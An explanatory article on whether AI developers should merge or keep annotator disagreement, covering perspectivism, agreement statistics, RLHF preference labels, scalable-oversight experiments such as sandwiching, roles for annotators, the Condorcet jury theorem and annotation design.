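# Keeping or Merging Annotator Disagreement When Training and Overseeing AI

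## Two ways to treat disagreement between annotators

Developers train and test many AI systems on human judgements. People called annotators (some authors write "raters") mark which comments are toxic, for example, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Annotators often disagree about the same item, and the developer has to decide how to handle the disagreement. The older practice is to merge the judgements into a single label that is treated as correct. The alternative, perspectivism, is to keep them separate, on the view that some of the disagreement is legitimate and worth knowing about.

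Suppose ten annotators read a comment from a news site and seven call it toxic. A developer who merges the labels takes a majority vote and stores only "toxic", so nobody can later recover the ten original labels from the data. The developer then trains a model to answer "toxic" and counts "not toxic" as wrong. A perspectivist developer stores all ten labels, each with a code for the annotator who gave it. Anyone with these labels can compute the soft label, which is the distribution of the annotators' labels (here 70% toxic and 30% not toxic), and can train a model to predict either that distribution or each annotator's answer.

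The two practices also count errors differently. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a public competition for models that learn from disagreement. For yes-or-no labels they used two scores. One is the distance between the predicted and the actual soft label, which adds up the gap on each label. The other is the share of annotators whose own answer the model gets wrong. Applied to the comment, beside ordinary scoring against the majority label, they give:

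| What the model predicts | Error against "toxic" | Distance from the soft label | Share of annotators mispredicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten say toxic | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Seven say toxic, with the right three dissenting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven say toxic, with the wrong three dissenting | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| All ten say not toxic | 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Three of these four models score equally well against the merged label. Scoring against the soft label reveals the error in the model that predicts unanimity, but not in the model that predicts the right proportions and attributes the dissent to the wrong annotators. That model misses three annotators who dissented and wrongly predicts that three others did.

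The example has a real counterpart in data from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that has since closed. Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, released the comments with the individual labels of almost 9,000 annotators. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* illustrates the purpose with the same numbers: if seven people in ten call a comment toxic, a system might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic. The software library TensorFlow distributes a version with only the fraction of annotators who chose each label. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, a 2020 paper on bias in toxicity classifiers, then applied a cutoff of 0.5 to the fraction, so a comment with a score of 0.83 became simply "toxic", as would one with 0.51. Someone who never met the annotators can therefore merge their labels long after collection.

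### Annotation and the reference label

Annotation is the act of attaching labels to items, and also the resulting labels, which may be categories, points on a scale or preferences. Developers score a model against a single reference label, or gold label, for each item. When several annotators have labelled an item, developers usually choose the reference label by majority vote, taking the label that most annotators gave. For scales, they commonly take the average.

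Merging annotations assumes a single ground truth, meaning that each item has one correct label and the annotations serve to find it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators under this assumption as noisy approximators of the truth. More refined methods, such as the Dawid–Skene model, estimate each annotator's reliability before merging the labels, but they still assume one correct label per item.

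Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that a single label makes sense when people largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but not for questions like "Is this comment toxic?" However, Fleisig and colleagues cite work in which annotators disagreed even about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird".

Averaging can produce a rating that no annotator would give. In one dataset from the competition, four annotators rated how close two questions were in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. The questions were "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" The ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4. Their average is 1.25, a mildly positive rating that matches none of the four annotators' views. This item is contested, meaning that competent annotators label it differently. When they agree, the item is settled,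 and it makes little difference whether the developer keeps or merges their labels.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) call the alternative "data perspectivism". They argue for moving away from datasets that majority vote has reduced to one label per item, and towards methods that carry the annotators' different views into the system. In a later version under the same title, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) state the position more strongly, saying that perspectivism opposes both removing disagreement and presuming that the merged label is correct. They mean this to cover medical diagnosis as well as matters of taste and manners. In *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey of datasets and methods, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) likewise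 found that annotators often disagree systematically in language tasks that seem objective.

Basile and colleagues distinguish two forms of perspectivism. Weak perspectivism concerns only how the developer arrives at the label. The developer collects several views of each item, then outputs one label. They may use a weighted vote, or have experts discuss a case and agree on a label. A stricter rule that Basile and colleagues list asks for at least twelve annotators, keeps the majority label if the majority is statistically significant, and otherwise discards the item. Seven out of ten would not pass such a significance test, since ten tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads about 17% of the time. The weak form takes more care over disagreement than a simple vote does, but it still ends with one label or none. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on political text, defines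 weak perspectivism in much the same way.

Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels through training and evaluation. The easiest way needs no new algorithm. The developer puts ten copies of the comment in the training set, seven labeled toxic and three labeled not toxic. Another way is to train one model to predict both the majority label and each annotator's own label. The line between the strong and weak forms is slightly blurry, since Basile and colleagues present copying as the easiest version of the strong form but list it as weak in their table of methods.

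The strong form is harder to carry out in evaluation than in training. Fleisig and colleagues, following Plank, observe that most perspectivist papers train models on individual annotators' labels but still score them against merged ones. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped merged-label scoring entirely in the 2025 competition, but that competition is about disagreement, and the habit is still strong elsewhere.

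Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in annotation. She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. For example, if someone asks "Everything ok?" and hears "I'm just mad at my agent", two careful readers may differ on whether the reply means yes or no, and neither has made a mistake. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention, so perspectivism does not require keeping every label. Of the three annotators who did not find the comment toxic, two may have a considered view about rude language and one may have pressed the wrong button, but the ten stored labels look the same either way. Most of the literature still uses "disagreement", which is harmless as long as the word leaves open whether anybody is wrong.

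### What an agreement score can and cannot reveal

Developers usually measure how far their annotators agree before they decide what to do with the labels. The raw percentage misleads, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Chance-corrected measures, of which Cohen's kappa is the best known, take the agreement that annotators reached beyond chance as a share of the agreement that was there to be reached:

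chance-corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two annotators give the same label to 80% of the comments, and each of them calls half the comments toxic. They would both say "toxic" on 25% of the comments by chance and both say "not toxic" on another 25%, so the expected agreement is 50%. The measure is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

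The correction matters most when one label is rare, as toxicity usually is. Only about 8% of the comments in the Civil Comments data count as toxic, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). If the two annotators each call just 10% of comments toxic, the expected agreement rises to 82%, and the same observed 80% gives a score of −0.11. The score is this low because, at those rates, 80% agreement means the two never called the same comment toxic.

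A low agreement value does not show why annotators disagreed. They may have been careless, the instructions may have been vague, the comments may be ambiguous, or the annotators may hold different views about what people should be allowed to say. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, object that the standard measures "conflate ambiguity with unreliability". Some disagreement certainly does come from unreliability, and they cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. But agreement can also be low among specialists. Basile and colleagues report a kappa of 0.25 for the grading of ovarian cancer slides, and a hospital could not determine from that number alone whether to retrain its pathologists or rethink the grades.

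The missing cause matters because different causes need different remedies. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* separates disagreement that better design can reduce from disagreement that it cannot. If the guidelines or response format cause the disagreement, the developer should redesign the task. If annotators differ in competence and the answer can be checked, the developer can weight their labels by accuracy and merge them. Neither remedy will resolve disagreement that comes from who the annotators are.

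A single agreement score for a whole dataset doesn't show which items are contested. When seven of ten annotators call a comment toxic and three don't, only 24 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators agree, or 53%. A dataset with a respectable overall score can contain many such comments.

### From human preferences to a trained model

In training from human feedback, the annotator's label is a preference between responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on the wider field, sets out the usual sequence. Developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good responses. This model then writes several responses to the same prompt, and annotators rank or compare them. From the comparisons, the developers train a reward model, a separate model that scores each response, so that the responses people preferred tend to score higher.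 The Bradley–Terry model is the usual link between scores and choices. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to write responses that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In practice, they repeat this loop many times. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) recounts that Christiano and colleagues pioneered the approach in 2017 on Atari games and robotic agents, and that Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to language models in 2022 with InstructGPT. Some variants train on the comparisons directly, without a reward model, and others replace the annotators with an AI judge, a language model that rates or compares outputs.

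Disagreement is harder to see in this process than in a table of toxicity labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which treats the subject as a statistical problem, describes inferring a reward from "noisy and potentially heterogeneous human preferences". "Noisy" suggests that people imperfectly report one true preference, while "heterogeneous" suggests that there are several true preferences. If seven annotators prefer answer A and three prefer answer B, a standard reward model gives each answer a single score for all ten annotators, even if the developer has stored every vote.

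### Oversight experiments and sandwiching

Everything so far assumes that annotators can tell a good answer from a bad one, which becomes doubtful as AI systems take on harder work. An overseer is a person, possibly with AI assistance, who must judge the work of a system that may be more capable than they are. An oversight experiment measures how well overseers do this with a given method of assistance. Such experiments need a way to tell whether the overseers judged correctly, even when the overseers cannot check the work themselves. Sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, provides one by using tasks on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and experts assess how well they did only at the end. If non-experts with AI help come close to the experts' standard,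 that is some evidence that the same method would work where no expert is available.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version of sandwiching. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, drawn largely from practice exams, with and without an unreliable chat assistant. They got 57% right alone, the assistant got 66% at best by itself, and participants using the assistant got 75%. Experts would get an estimated 90%. On a second task, answering questions about a long story in five minutes, the corresponding figures were 49%, 67%, 77% and 94%. Each group had only five members, and the researchers excluded one from each who had beaten the model unaided, because sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model at the task.

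Bowman and colleagues used an existing answer key in place of experts, a shortcut they acknowledge. They add that "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" make the setting controlled and rather unrealistic. The answer key is a reference label, and it allows each question only one right answer.

Later experiments have kept the single reference even when the task is to find out what someone wants. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had non-experts, most of them simulated by a language model, specify a website by answering a series of simple questions. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the specification, this method raised the share of requirements met to 0.554, from 0.359 with free-form conversation. The requirements for each website came from one fixed document, which a language model had compiled from a real site. The researchers treated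 this document as the user's true intent, so the score doesn't account for cases where two experts would have built different websites from the same request.

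## Deciding what a label is supposed to record

Ten people who mark a comment as toxic or not toxic may be answering different questions. One might apply the site's rules as she understands them, another might guess how most readers would react, and another might report his own feelings. Their labels look alike in the data, but neither a majority vote nor a soft label made from them has a clear meaning. So a developer has to decide what the label should record before choosing whether to merge or keep disagreement.

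### Three roles for annotators

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the process that turns their preferences into a reward model. The roles are extension, evidence and authority, and they differ in what reason, if any, a developer has to accept a label he or she disagrees with.

In Coyne's extension model, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. The right label is the one the designers would have chosen, so they can freely overrule an annotator. One example Coyne gives is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The developers answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cutoff when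 choosing annotators.

When labels serve as evidence, annotators know something the designers don't, and their labels give the designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may concern a fact, such as the safe dose of a medicine, or a community's views, such as whether its members find a word offensive. Coyne puts a 2022 Anthropic paper by Bai and colleagues in this category because Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and did not filter the workers by agreement. That leaves open whether the workers were giving evidence about harm or about what people like them consider harmful.

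Under the authority model, annotators get to decide because of who they are, whether or not they are likely to be right. A single annotator has no such standing, but Coyne suggests that a group can acquire it, as a sort of "mini-legislature", if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to follow its decisions. A company that overrules the group whenever it dislikes the result has not really consented, and has returned to the extension model. Coyne warns that if such a company still advertises the process as independent, it will look less responsible for its system than it is.

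Coyne draws different practical advice from each role:

| Role | Whom to recruit | Example of a question | Is agreement a sign of quality? | Merge the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Yes, and so is a match with the designers' own labels | Usually |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Yes | Usually |
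| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of what the community thinks | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | No | No, keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | No | Depends on what is fair |

Agreement among annotators is a sign of quality only when they are all trying to find the same correct answer. If half of a community finds a word offensive, a sample of annotators that splits evenly represents the community well, and a developer who removes the annotators on one side makes the sample less representative.

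When annotators have the authority to decide, Coyne treats majority rule as the default way to settle a dispute. People who lose one vote have reason to accept the result if they can expect to win others. That reason weakens if the same minority loses every time, and the developer may then need to give that minority's votes more weight.

Coyne chooses a role by considering what would make an answer correct. Doctors can supply evidence about a dosage, and a community can supply evidence about whether song lyrics offend it. Extension is enough for deciding whether a company's chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because nobody outside the company has much claim to decide that. Coyne's example for authority is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the public should have a say in whether the chatbot takes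 a stance. Questions about the same topic can therefore call for different roles.

### One harmfulness question under each role

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to fast for five days on water alone. The chatbot gives a day-by-day plan and advises seeing a doctor first. Ten annotators judge whether the answer is harmful; seven say yes and three say no.

Suppose the company's rules allow information about legal but risky activities as long as it comes with a warning. Under extension, the label should then be "not harmful". The seven annotators who chose "harmful" are wrong, and a majority vote would record their answer. The developer needs to find out whether they missed the rule or the rule is unclear.

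If the label is supposed to be evidence about a fact, the question is whether someone who follows the plan is likely to be injured, and the ten annotators should be doctors. Seven votes out of ten are then evidence that the plan is harmful. The developer should still ask the other three doctors for their reasons, because they may be the only ones who have treated fasting patients. If they know no more than the rest, it is reasonable to merge the votes into one label.

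If the label is meant as evidence about a community's views, it should record 70%, but ten annotators are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they are a random sample, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way. With 400 people, it would be about 4.5 points.

If the label records a decision the panel has the authority to make, the panel votes on whether the chatbot should be allowed to answer this way, and the majority forbids it. The three members who voted to allow it were outvoted, but they didn't make a mistake. The developer can train the model on the majority's decision, but should keep the individual votes to check whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted.

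The same seven-to-three split has produced "not harmful", "harmful", "70%" and "forbidden". Some roles can be combined. A jury, in an example Coyne takes from the philosopher David Estlund, has a claim on people's obedience both because its members are chosen at random and because it tends to get the facts right. Designers can also choose to follow the experts or the community as their own preference, in which case extension uses the methods of the evidence role. Extension and authority cannot be combined, because a developer cannot select people for agreeing with the company and also claim that they speak independently for the public.

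Coyne's main recommendation is to split a broad quality such as harmlessness into parts and collect labels for each part under a suitable role. For the fasting plan, doctors could estimate the risk of injury, and a representative panel could decide how much risk an adult may choose to run. This costs more, and somebody still has to weigh the parts against one another. Coyne concedes that the weighing is also a question for designers, evidence or a representative body, so it requires its own choice of role.

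### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Annotators need to know which role they are meant to fill. InstructGPT's annotators had instructions to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne objects that an annotator could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal sense of the words. He suspects that such instructions partly explain the low agreement between annotators in much of the field.

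*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of labeling data for natural language processing (NLP). In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one belief that the guidelines spell out, while in descriptive annotation they give their own views. A company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, and a researcher who studies opinions about hate speech needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach superior, but they complain that most dataset creators hadn't chosen between them and so produced data that fit no clear purpose.

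They divided 60 annotators at random into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two annotators:

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 74% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
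| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

Asking annotators about criteria did not by itself improve agreement. Those given only a short definition disagreed as much as those asked for their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. The annotators with the definition had probably fallen back on their own opinions. A developer who writes a one-paragraph definition of toxicity and then takes a majority vote will probably get the prevailing opinion among whichever annotators did the work.

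The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply a detailed rule consistently, but it isn't evidence that the rule is good. A company could write a bad definition of hate speech and get the same score. However, because the rule is written down, outsiders can read it and object, which Röttger and colleagues count as a benefit of prescriptive annotation.

Wording matters when it changes what seems to be at stake. Fleisig and colleagues describe a study by Balagopalan and colleagues in which annotators judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code that used the same description. Annotators were less willing to report a violation than to report the features that constituted it. A developer who collects factual descriptions and converts them into violations will therefore build a stricter system than the annotators would have chosen.

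Prescriptive annotation fits extension, and descriptive annotation fits authority and most evidence about a community's views. Expert evidence doesn't fit either type well, because a doctor who judges a fasting plan isn't applying the designers' belief or expressing a personal feeling.

The descriptive approach has its own drawbacks. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs on each item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. They cite a study that gathered toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Disagreement is also harder to interpret than under prescriptive annotation, where the developer responds to it by correcting an annotator or repairing the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, it may reflect either a mistake or the difference in beliefs that the developer wanted to measure.

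### When a majority is more reliable than its members

The best argument for merging is more than two centuries old. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved what is now his jury theorem. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each of n voters has the same probability p of choosing it, independently of the others. For odd n, the probability that the majority is correct is the sum of the chances of every winning count:

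P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for all k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n voters are right. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are about 31%, 36% and 17%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With nine annotators the figure is about 90%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. If there is one correct answer, a developer who merges nine such labels gets a label that is much more likely to be right than any single annotator's.

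Adding annotators to a majority vote makes the label less accurate when annotators are more often wrong than right. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time and a majority of nine about 27%. This can happen on items that mislead most readers, such as a true technical claim that sounds false, or an insult that only members of the group it targets will recognise.

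Independence is the harder condition to meet. Annotators who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes become correlated when they have common causes, such as the same evidence, language, concepts or working conditions. If one voter is wrong, the others are then more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose that a quarter of the comments are in a dialect that none of the annotators speaks. Each annotator is right 40% of the time on these comments and 80% on the others, which is still 70% overall, as before. But the majority of nine is now right about 80% of the time instead of 90%, because it gets 98% of the familiar comments right and only 27% of the dialect comments. A very large group would do worse than the nine, scoring 75%, because it would get every familiar comment right and every dialect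 comment wrong. A developer would therefore do better to find one reliable annotator who speaks the dialect than to hire another hundred who don't.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough size for the loss:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine AI judges that decided whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

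People did better, with Kohli estimating that ten human labels carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The estimate is rough because Kohli drew labels from a pool instead of following particular people from item to item. Kohli also counts a label as an error if it differs from the majority of 100 annotators, though on a contested item it may be a defensible reading. Still, even a developer who believes each item has a single correct answer has a reason to recruit varied annotators, since people with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistakes.

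Condorcet's argument also needs a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Under extension, that answer is the designers' judgement, and questions of fact have one too. When labels are meant to record a community's views, the correct answer is the proportion of people who hold each view. More annotators will estimate that proportion better, but a majority vote discards it. Under authority, there may be no correct answer for the panel to find. The developer then has to defend majority rule as fair, and the theorem doesn't help with that. The theorem may still apply to moral questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a society's shared norms could fix the right answer, as long as they exist before the vote.

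### Can a dissenting label be wrong?

The case for preserving labels depends on some disagreement being legitimate. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), a paper on evaluation, defines subjectivity as the existence of several valid ground truths. This definition does not explain what makes an answer valid. A workable test is whether the annotators understood the item and the question, and whether the question allows more than one answer. By this test, legitimacy depends on the annotator's role. An annotator who knows the company's rule on fasting advice and rejects it gives a wrong label under extension but a valid one in an opinion survey.

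Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, argues that perspectivists confuse truth with sincerity. He compares their position to the postmodern idea that there are many equal truths, which he blames for pseudoscience and post-truth politics. He criticizes a 2015 article by Aroyo and Welty that presented "crowd truth" as a new theory of truth. Valette replies that an annotator who honestly reports a reaction reveals something about the annotator, not the text. He adds that if reactions are the data, the developer ought to record whether the annotator was tired, hungry or worried about the future.

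Perspectivists usually defend a narrower position than the one Valette attacks. According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, strong perspectivism accepts that factual tasks have a ground truth, and holds only that in evaluative tasks the distribution of labels is itself the object of study. The claim that 70% of a community finds a comment toxic is not relativist, because it is either true or false, and a bad survey can get it wrong. Such a survey needs sincere answers from its respondents. Perspectivists also accept that some labels are errors, and they set those aside.

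But the reply does not cover everything perspectivists have claimed. Basile and colleagues, who apply perspectivism to medical diagnosis too, call full objectivity "a mirage", arguing that every judgement comes from some situation. A patient still either has the disease or does not. Disagreement among pathologists is worth keeping as a measure of how uncertain the diagnosis is, but it does not make each diagnosis valid. Valette's objection succeeds against perspectivism about facts of this kind and against loose talk of many truths. It has little force where the developer wants to know what people think, or wants them to decide.

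Annotation is often tedious and badly paid, and Valette also suspects that poor working conditions cause some of the variation that perspectivists value. If he is right, keeping every label would preserve the effects of fatigue without helping the workers.

Mistakes and considered disagreement look the same in the stored labels, so a developer needs another way to tell them apart. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) treats reliability as an annotator's consistency, whatever position the annotator takes. A developer can check consistency by showing an annotator the same comment twice. This catches careless work, but it can miss an annotator who misreads the instructions the same way each time.

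Annotators can also disagree because the categories are poorly defined. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) criticises methods that learn from disagreement for not testing whether vague criteria or overlapping labels caused it. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) acknowledges that it does not estimate how much of the variation in its own work is error. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and ask when it is possible at all. Developers can make some progress by collecting evidence about why annotators disagree.

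### Who decides which answers to allow

Someone has to decide which answers to a question are reasonable. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which an annotator could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". The limits are much harder to set for hate speech, and perspectivist researchers usually don't state them. Fleisig and colleagues object that unwritten limits are hard to contest, even when they are plainly unfair. They want developers to state before labelling starts whether the problem has a correct answer, whose perspectives count, and whether some count more than others.

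Fleisig and colleagues separate two meanings of "bias" that developers often confuse. An annotator whose labels lie far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense, but may not be prejudiced. If the annotator belongs to the community that a comment attacks and knows the context, the average may instead reflect the other annotators' prejudice. A developer who gives less weight to annotators for disagreeing with the majority would then be discounting the best-informed person in the group.

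Fleisig and colleagues propose treating lived experience as expertise and choosing a point between "democratic" labelling, where everyone counts equally, and "expert-driven" labelling. Coyne's roles show that there are two reasons to give members of an affected group more weight. They may know more about the harm, which makes them better witnesses, or they may have more to lose, which gives them a stronger claim to decide. Only the first reason lapses if someone else turns out to be better informed.

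Fleisig and colleagues argue that giving each user a model that shares their view still leaves developers with a hard decision about when to personalise. A chatbot can helpfully explain the same science at different levels to different students, but it should not confirm misinformation a user already believes.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction, even one based on direct measurement. Somebody chooses what to observe, which instruments and categories to use, and who assigns the categories. They describe a model trained to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, which reached 74% accuracy. A new model trained on the same pixels sorted into 5 broader types reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the labels are for. Mission planners who use the model to choose a landing site, for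 example, have to know which differences in terrain matter to a rover.

Their mushroom example is closer to the question of merging. A popular dataset labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using a field guide that also had a class for unknown edibility. The dataset's creators put the unknown mushrooms in with the poisonous ones and did not record which they were, so later researchers cannot separate them. Merging the two classes is sensible if the label is used to avoid eating poisonous mushrooms, but it is misleading for someone who studies toxins.

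A constructed label can still be wrong. A mushroom's effect on the person who eats it, for example, does not depend on the label. Högberg and colleagues want developers to document the choices behind their labels and to say in which settings the labels are reliable, which they call "situated reliability". They do not conclude that all constructions are equally good. Their argument also does not favour separate labels over merged ones, since ten separate votes still reflect somebody's choice of question and annotators.

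They also recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and evaluating models against each. For example, a developer of a toxicity filter could score two models against the company's policy, and then against the views of the people the comments target. If the same model scores higher both times, the choice of ground truth matters little for choosing between the models. Otherwise, the developer has to decide whether the filter is meant to apply the policy or reflect the views of the people targeted.

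## Collecting labels that show why annotators disagree

The design of an annotation task determines whether anyone can later tell an annotator's considered view from a mistake. The usual design makes this difficult. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that three to five annotators typically label each item, and that the data often lack persistent IDs linking each annotator's labels across items.

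### What a 2–1 split can mean

Suppose two of three annotators call a comment toxic and the third doesn't. Perhaps 30% of people who understand the comment and the question think it isn't toxic, and the third annotator is one of them. Or perhaps everyone would call it toxic on reflection, but each annotator has a 10% chance of mislabeling it by accident. Three annotators will split two to one on 63% of comments of the first, contested kind and 27% of comments of the second, settled kind. If four in five comments are settled, nearly two thirds of the splits will come from comments that nobody really disagrees about. Three annotators will also miss many real disagreements, because they will label 37% of the contested comments unanimously.

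Ten annotators would do better, because at least three would answer "not toxic" on 62% of the contested comments but only 7% of the settled ones. However, adding more annotators cannot help distinguish a comment that 30% of people consider harmless from one that 30% misread.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, explain the problem with a model from survey research. In simplified form, an annotator's answer depends on five things:

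answer = shared reading of the item + difficulty of the item + annotator's general tendency + annotator's own reading of this item + passing slip

A developer can estimate an annotator's general tendency, such as strictness, if each label includes the annotator's code, because the tendency affects many items. The annotator's own reading of an item and a passing slip are both specific to that annotator and that item. If the annotator rates the item only once, the data contain only the sum of the two, and no statistical method can separate them without further assumptions. A second rating from the same annotator helps because the annotator should repeat a considered reading but usually won't repeat a slip.

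### How many annotators per item

With a fixed budget, more annotators per item means fewer items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the best balance for telling which of two models performs better. On every dataset they tested, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for at least one way of scoring, and the smallest budget that was enough almost always used more than ten annotators per item. So a developer who can collect 1,000 labels might do better with 50 items and 20 annotators each than with 333 items and three annotators each.

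The right number of labels per item also depends on what the labels are for. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on samples from a dataset with 100 labels per item. The models achieved most of the possible improvement in predicting the soft label with about ten labels per item, but needed 20 to 50 to learn which items were contested.

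*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) provides evidence on the other side. It found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of translation systems than rating half as many documents twice each. The comparison went no higher than two ratings per document, but the result makes sense for ranking. A ranking averages over all the documents, so the developer doesn't need to know whether people disagree about a particular one.

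Most of these calculations treat every label as independent, although one person usually labels many items. If an unusually strict annotator labels twenty comments, that strictness affects all twenty labels, so they carry less information than labels from twenty different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues measured the effect with simulations based on real labels. In one dataset, the same small group had labeled each batch of 20 comments. Accounting for this raised the number of labels needed to compare two models' accuracy from 500 to 2,500. In another dataset, 123 people had all judged the same 350 conversations for safety. On some scores, accounting for who gave each label raised the best number of annotators per item from 40 to 100, the highest number tested.

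### Who the annotators are

Assigning each annotator a lasting code takes almost no effort and lets a developer check whether the same people dissent every time, or whether a few people produced most of the labels. Neither check is possible with anonymous labels. Fleisig and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing projects often set no limit on how much one person may label, so a dataset may reflect the opinions of its most prolific annotators.

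Information about annotators' backgrounds is less useful than developers might expect. In the research that Fleisig and colleagues review, race helped predict disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education did not. People's use of social media, and whether they thought toxic content online was a problem, helped a great deal. *Who and What?* (2026), a statistical analysis of annotators and texts, attributes much of the variation to how individuals respond to particular items, rather than to annotators' characteristics or the items alone. A developer who knows that a dissenting annotator is a 45-year-old woman therefore knows little about why she dissented, and might learn more by asking about her experience of online abuse.

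Demographic questions are still useful for checking whether the annotators resemble the people the system will affect, which matters if the labels are meant to represent a community or carry its authority.

### Asking the same person twice

Researchers rarely ask annotators to label the same item more than once. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 publications on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. In their own experiment, which Xu and Jurgens cite on inconsistent annotators, 16 people labeled 50 items for each of four tasks, then relabeled them two weeks later. The tasks included judging whether a text was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. People repeated their earlier answer 74% of the time, and the most consistent person did so 82% of the time. The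 experiment used items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary items.

Annotators agreed with themselves 74% of the time and with each other 67% of the time. If they all had the same leanings on each item, they would agree with each other as often as with themselves, so about 26 of the 33 percentage points of disagreement between them would remain. By this rough estimate, only the other seven or so reflect stable differences between annotators.

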